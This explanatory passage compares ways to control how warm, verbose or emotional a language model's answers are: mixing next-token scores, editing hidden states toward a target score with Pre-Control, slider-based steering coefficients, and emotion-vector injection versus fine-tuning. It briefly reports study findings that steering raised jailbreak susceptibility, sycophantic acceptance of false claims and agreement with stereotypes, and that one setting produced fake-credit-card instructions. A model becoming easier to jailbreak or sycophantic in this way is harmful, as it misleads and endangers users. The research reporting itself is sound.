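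Both combinations have an average level of 2, but the geometric mixture favours answers that aren't very unlikely under either model, which here are the ones in the middle.

### Why mixing token by token is only an approximation

The proof is about whole answers, and nobody can compute the mixture over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues instead mix the scores, or *logits*, that each model assigns to the next token. If h_ref and h_tuned are the two sets of scores, the next token's probabilities are

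$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results. This division makes the method approximate, because the token-by-token version divides at every step by a number that depends on the text so far, while the whole-answer formula divides once, by the same number for every answer.

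Suppose the reference model and the tuned model both start half their replies with "Sure" and half with "Well". After "Sure", they always write the same ending. After "Well", the reference model writes a neutral ending 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, and the tuned model does the reverse. At λ = 0.5, token-by-token mixing leaves each opening at 50%. In the whole-answer mixture, each of the two "Well" replies has a weight of 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15, for a total of 0.3, and the "Sure" reply has a weight of 0.5. The correct share for "Sure" is therefore 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Token-by-token mixing gives too much probability to openings after which the models disagree.

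Liu and colleagues report that, despite the approximation, their mixed models behaved much like models retrained at the corresponding β. They also show how changing λ affected the answers that Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, gave to a user who asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the mixture gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it said that it didn't condone crime and then gave a general overview, which combines the two extremes instead of falling between them. At λ = 1 it advised against the idea, and at λ = 10 the warning was losing coherence, with words running together.

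Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Averaging the parameters of the reference and tuned models avoids this, but it performed worse in tests by the same team. They suggest using the mixture to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to reproduce the mixture's next-token probabilities, so each answer needs only the time and memory of a single model.

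### Editing hidden states to reach a target score

Neither kind of λ specifies a level of warmth or length, so the developer has to measure what each value produces. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control* (Zhang et al.) starts from the target score instead. Its method, Pre-Control, works on the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes from the text so far and uses to choose the next token.

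First, they train a small network, the *value function*, to predict the finished answer's score from the hidden state. A separate reward model scores a set of finished answers to provide the training data. Unfinished answers have no score, so they train the network on a blend of the final score and its own predictions from later in the same answer, a technique called temporal-difference learning.

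While the model writes, Pre-Control compares the prediction V(h) with the target τ and adjusts the hidden state h:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\nabla_h\big(V(h)-\tau\big)^2$$

Here α is the step size. If the predicted verbosity is 3 and the target is 2, each step moves h in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest. The steps stop when the prediction is close enough to the target. For several attributes, the method adds up the squared differences between predictions and targets.

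The team tested Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, two small open models. For general questions from HelpSteer2, they set targets for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. For programming questions from Code-UltraFeedback, the attributes were efficiency, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability. An answer counted as a success only if all five scores matched the target, and the test left out prompts on which the unmodified model already succeeded. These are the success rates for Llama:

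| Target scores | Prompting | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| General: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Code: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.8% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Code: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.7% |

Prompting means writing the target scores and an explanation of the scale into the prompt. MAT-Steer adds a learned direction to the hidden state for each attribute. RE-Control is the most informative comparison because its value function has the same design as Pre-Control's, but it only pushes the prediction in one direction, with no target at which to stop. RE-Control did about as well as prompting, and Pre-Control succeeded 1.5 to 4.7 times as often, which is direct evidence that having a stopping point helps.

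Most answers still failed to match all five target scores. This is a strict test, since a method that matched each score independently 60% of the time would match all five only 8% of the time. But answers to general questions also remained off target when measured by average distance, added up over the five attributes. That distance fell only from 2.19 to 2.16 for the first target, and from 2.95 to 1.95 for the last, where Pre-Control did best.

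The four targets in the table are also common combinations in the data. Llama's success rate was 1.8% when it was asked for 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 on general questions and 2.8% when it was asked for 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 on code. The same reward model supplied the value function's training scores and graded the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree that an answer was at the requested level.

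A target can lower more attributes than the developer wants, as one printed example shows. A user asked what "redundant UPS" (backup power) meant in a description of a data centre. The unmodified Llama wrote a long breakdown that scored 3 for both complexity and verbosity. Pre-Control's answer was two sentences long and scored 2 for both, but its target also reduced helpfulness, correctness and coherence from 4 to 3. A developer who only wanted a shorter answer would have set those three targets at 4.

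### Making training data at a chosen level

Ordinary preference data lacks pairs on both sides of a target level. A method that can generate answers at a chosen level could supply them. Zhang and colleagues list synthesizing preference data as one use of Pre-Control, but they report no experiment that trains a model on such pairs.

The developer would have to score the answers and discard those that miss the target. At Pre-Control's 8.0% success rate for the first target, collecting 1,000 answers would take about 12,600 attempts. Prompting would need about 18,600, but each attempt takes much less GPU time. Generating 434 answers took 0.02 GPU hours with prompting and 0.09 with Pre-Control, so prompting would take about 0.9 GPU hours in total and Pre-Control about 2.6, before scoring. For the code target of all 2s, where Pre-Control succeeded five times as often as prompting, the two would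 take about the same GPU time if the ratio of time per attempt is similar there. These estimates are rough because the timings are rounded, but they suggest that prompting and filtering is a serious alternative.

The team tested *distillation*, which means fine-tuning a model on another system's answers so that it behaves similarly without the extra machinery. They used Pre-Control to generate 15,000 answers with different balances of coherence and complexity, then trained Llama on them. The distilled model had a hypervolume of 16.8, compared with 15.3 for a model trained on the best answers from 50,000 ordinary samples. Producing the second model's data took almost four times as much computing. But hypervolume doesn't measure whether the distilled model can write at a requested level.

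### Steering coefficients as a seven-point scale

Another way to set the level is to scale the effect of an instruction. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a writing tool that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders. At each token, the tool runs the model with and without an instruction such as "Be formal", multiplies the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to the log-probabilities without the instruction. This is the same calculation as decoding-time realignment, but with the instructed model in place of the tuned one, so it needs no training.

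To test it, the team gave Qwen3-8B 100 writing requests from real chatbot conversations and controlled 35 style attributes across 30 settings, ten each with one, two and three attributes. The baseline was a numeric prompt such as "formality: 2/7". For the steering method, the seven levels were evenly spaced coefficients from −10 to 10, with level 4 at 0, which leaves the output unsteered.

A language model rated the intensity of each attribute from 1 to 7, and the team fitted a straight line to the ratings. A slope of 1 means that moving the dial up one level raises the rating by one point. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the average slope was 0.61 for steering and 0.32 for numeric prompts. To check the judge, three of the researchers rated 126 outputs. The agreement score (κ) was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings are therefore useful for averages but unreliable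 for any one answer.

An appendix to the same paper uses GPT-5.4 as the judge and gives slightly lower averages, 0.58 and 0.31. It also shows how much the slopes vary by attribute:

| Attribute | Numeric prompt | Steering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Immoderation | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Active | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
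| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Agreeable | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

Steering had the steeper slope for 30 of the 35 attributes. The other five, listed last in the table, include four kinds of friendliness. Perhaps a chat model is already so friendly that telling it to be friendly hardly changes its word choices, which leaves the coefficient little to amplify. Steering therefore did badly on warmth, one of the qualities developers are most likely to want at a middle level.

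Controlling several attributes at once also weakened the effect, with the average slope falling from 0.74 for one attribute to 0.43 for three. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe similar interference when developers add several steering directions to a model's hidden states. They use one classifier for all the attributes so that a single adjustment can account for interactions between them. They set the strength of this adjustment by searching for the largest coefficient at which a judge still finds the text coherent, which gives the strongest usable effect rather than a moderate one. A developer could instead search for the coefficient that produces a target score, provided that the score rises steadily with the coefficient.

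### Does a steeper slope mean a more accurate level?

A slope measures how much the ratings change across the dial, but says little about how close each one is to the requested level. Here are two invented dials:

| Requested level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual dial | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Three-step dial | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

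The second dial has a perfect slope but only three distinct settings, and its average error is almost the same as the first dial's. The first dial is more gradual and much more accurate for a request slightly above the middle. At level 5, its error is 0.4, compared with 1.33 for the second dial.

The steering method may have a similar problem. *From Words to Widgets* reports that the effect grew until λ was about 3.33 and then levelled off. On the tested scale, 3.33 is level 5, so levels 5, 6 and 7 probably produced about the same intensity. The team therefore limited the tool's slider to coefficients from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.5. That is sensible, but all seven positions on the new slider lie between levels 4 and 5 of the scale that produced the slopes, so the reported slopes don't describe the slider that people use.

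The paper also gives the slopes' average distance from 1, which was 0.40 for steering and 0.69 for numeric prompts. Most of the slopes are below 1, so this gap mainly reflects the steeper steering slopes. The average difference between the requested and rated levels, reported separately for each level, would answer the question directly.

In a user study, 12 people tried to reproduce sample texts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of four criteria with the sliders and 3.31 with prompts. The criteria were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an email was formal, so the study shows that the sliders helped people get the right kind of text, but it didn't measure whether they helped people get the right degree.

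### How later adjustment compares with fine-tuning

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested prompts, fine-tuning and later adjustment on the same models. They tried to make each model express a chosen emotion, such as joy or anger. Their later adjustment, *vector injection*, adds a fixed direction for the emotion to the hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. The table shows how often GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion in open-ended answers by Llama 3.1 8B, and how it rated their fluency and coherence out of 5:

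| Method | Emotion recognised | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Injection in two middle layers, coefficient 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Injection in two middle layers, coefficient 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Injection in all layers, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Injection in all layers, coefficient 0.8 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
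| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning and the stronger two-layer injection produced the emotion about equally often, but the fine-tuned model wrote better. Injection could beat every prompt on recognition, but the text was then barely coherent. Human annotators who rated a sample of the answers ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did.

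The methods ranked differently on control of intensity. Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" in the prompt had little effect on how often the emotion came through. Raising the injection coefficient or adding steps of supervised fine-tuning increased that frequency smoothly, while DPO's results changed unpredictably with more training. This measure only counts the answers that express the emotion, so it doesn't show whether each one sounds more joyful.

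The poor result for DPO is weak evidence about the methods in earlier sections, because no training pair favoured a middle level. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on examples with and without the emotion and set the intensity by the number of training steps. Pre-Control's experiments had no fine-tuned baseline. A direct comparison between Pre-Control and a model trained on requested scores, such as CPO's, would be more useful than either study.

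Both kinds of method had side effects. Injecting joy made Llama easier to jailbreak and less likely to correct false claims in a question, and prompting for joy also weakened its safety. Injecting anger increased toxic language but made the model leak less private information. Fine-tuning for neuroticism weakened resistance to jailbreaks, and injecting agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes. A developer who changes the level after training therefore still has to repeat the safety tests.

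The clearest difference is in cost:

| Method | Preparation | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for one level | a training run | ordinary |
| Averaging parameters | one specialist per reward | ordinary |
| Mixing next-token scores | one tuned model | about twice the time and memory |
| Pre-Control | 0.34 GPU hours for the value function | about 4.5 times the GPU time |
| Scaling an instruction's effect | none | one pass through the model per slider, plus two, for every token |

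With three sliders, the last method needs five passes per token. The tool runs them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computing. The extra computing is needed for every answer, whereas training is done once. For a product with a single default tone, it makes sense to find the level with one of the adjustable methods and then train a model to use that level. That doesn't work for a tool whose users move the slider themselves, unless the developer trains a model that takes the setting as an input.
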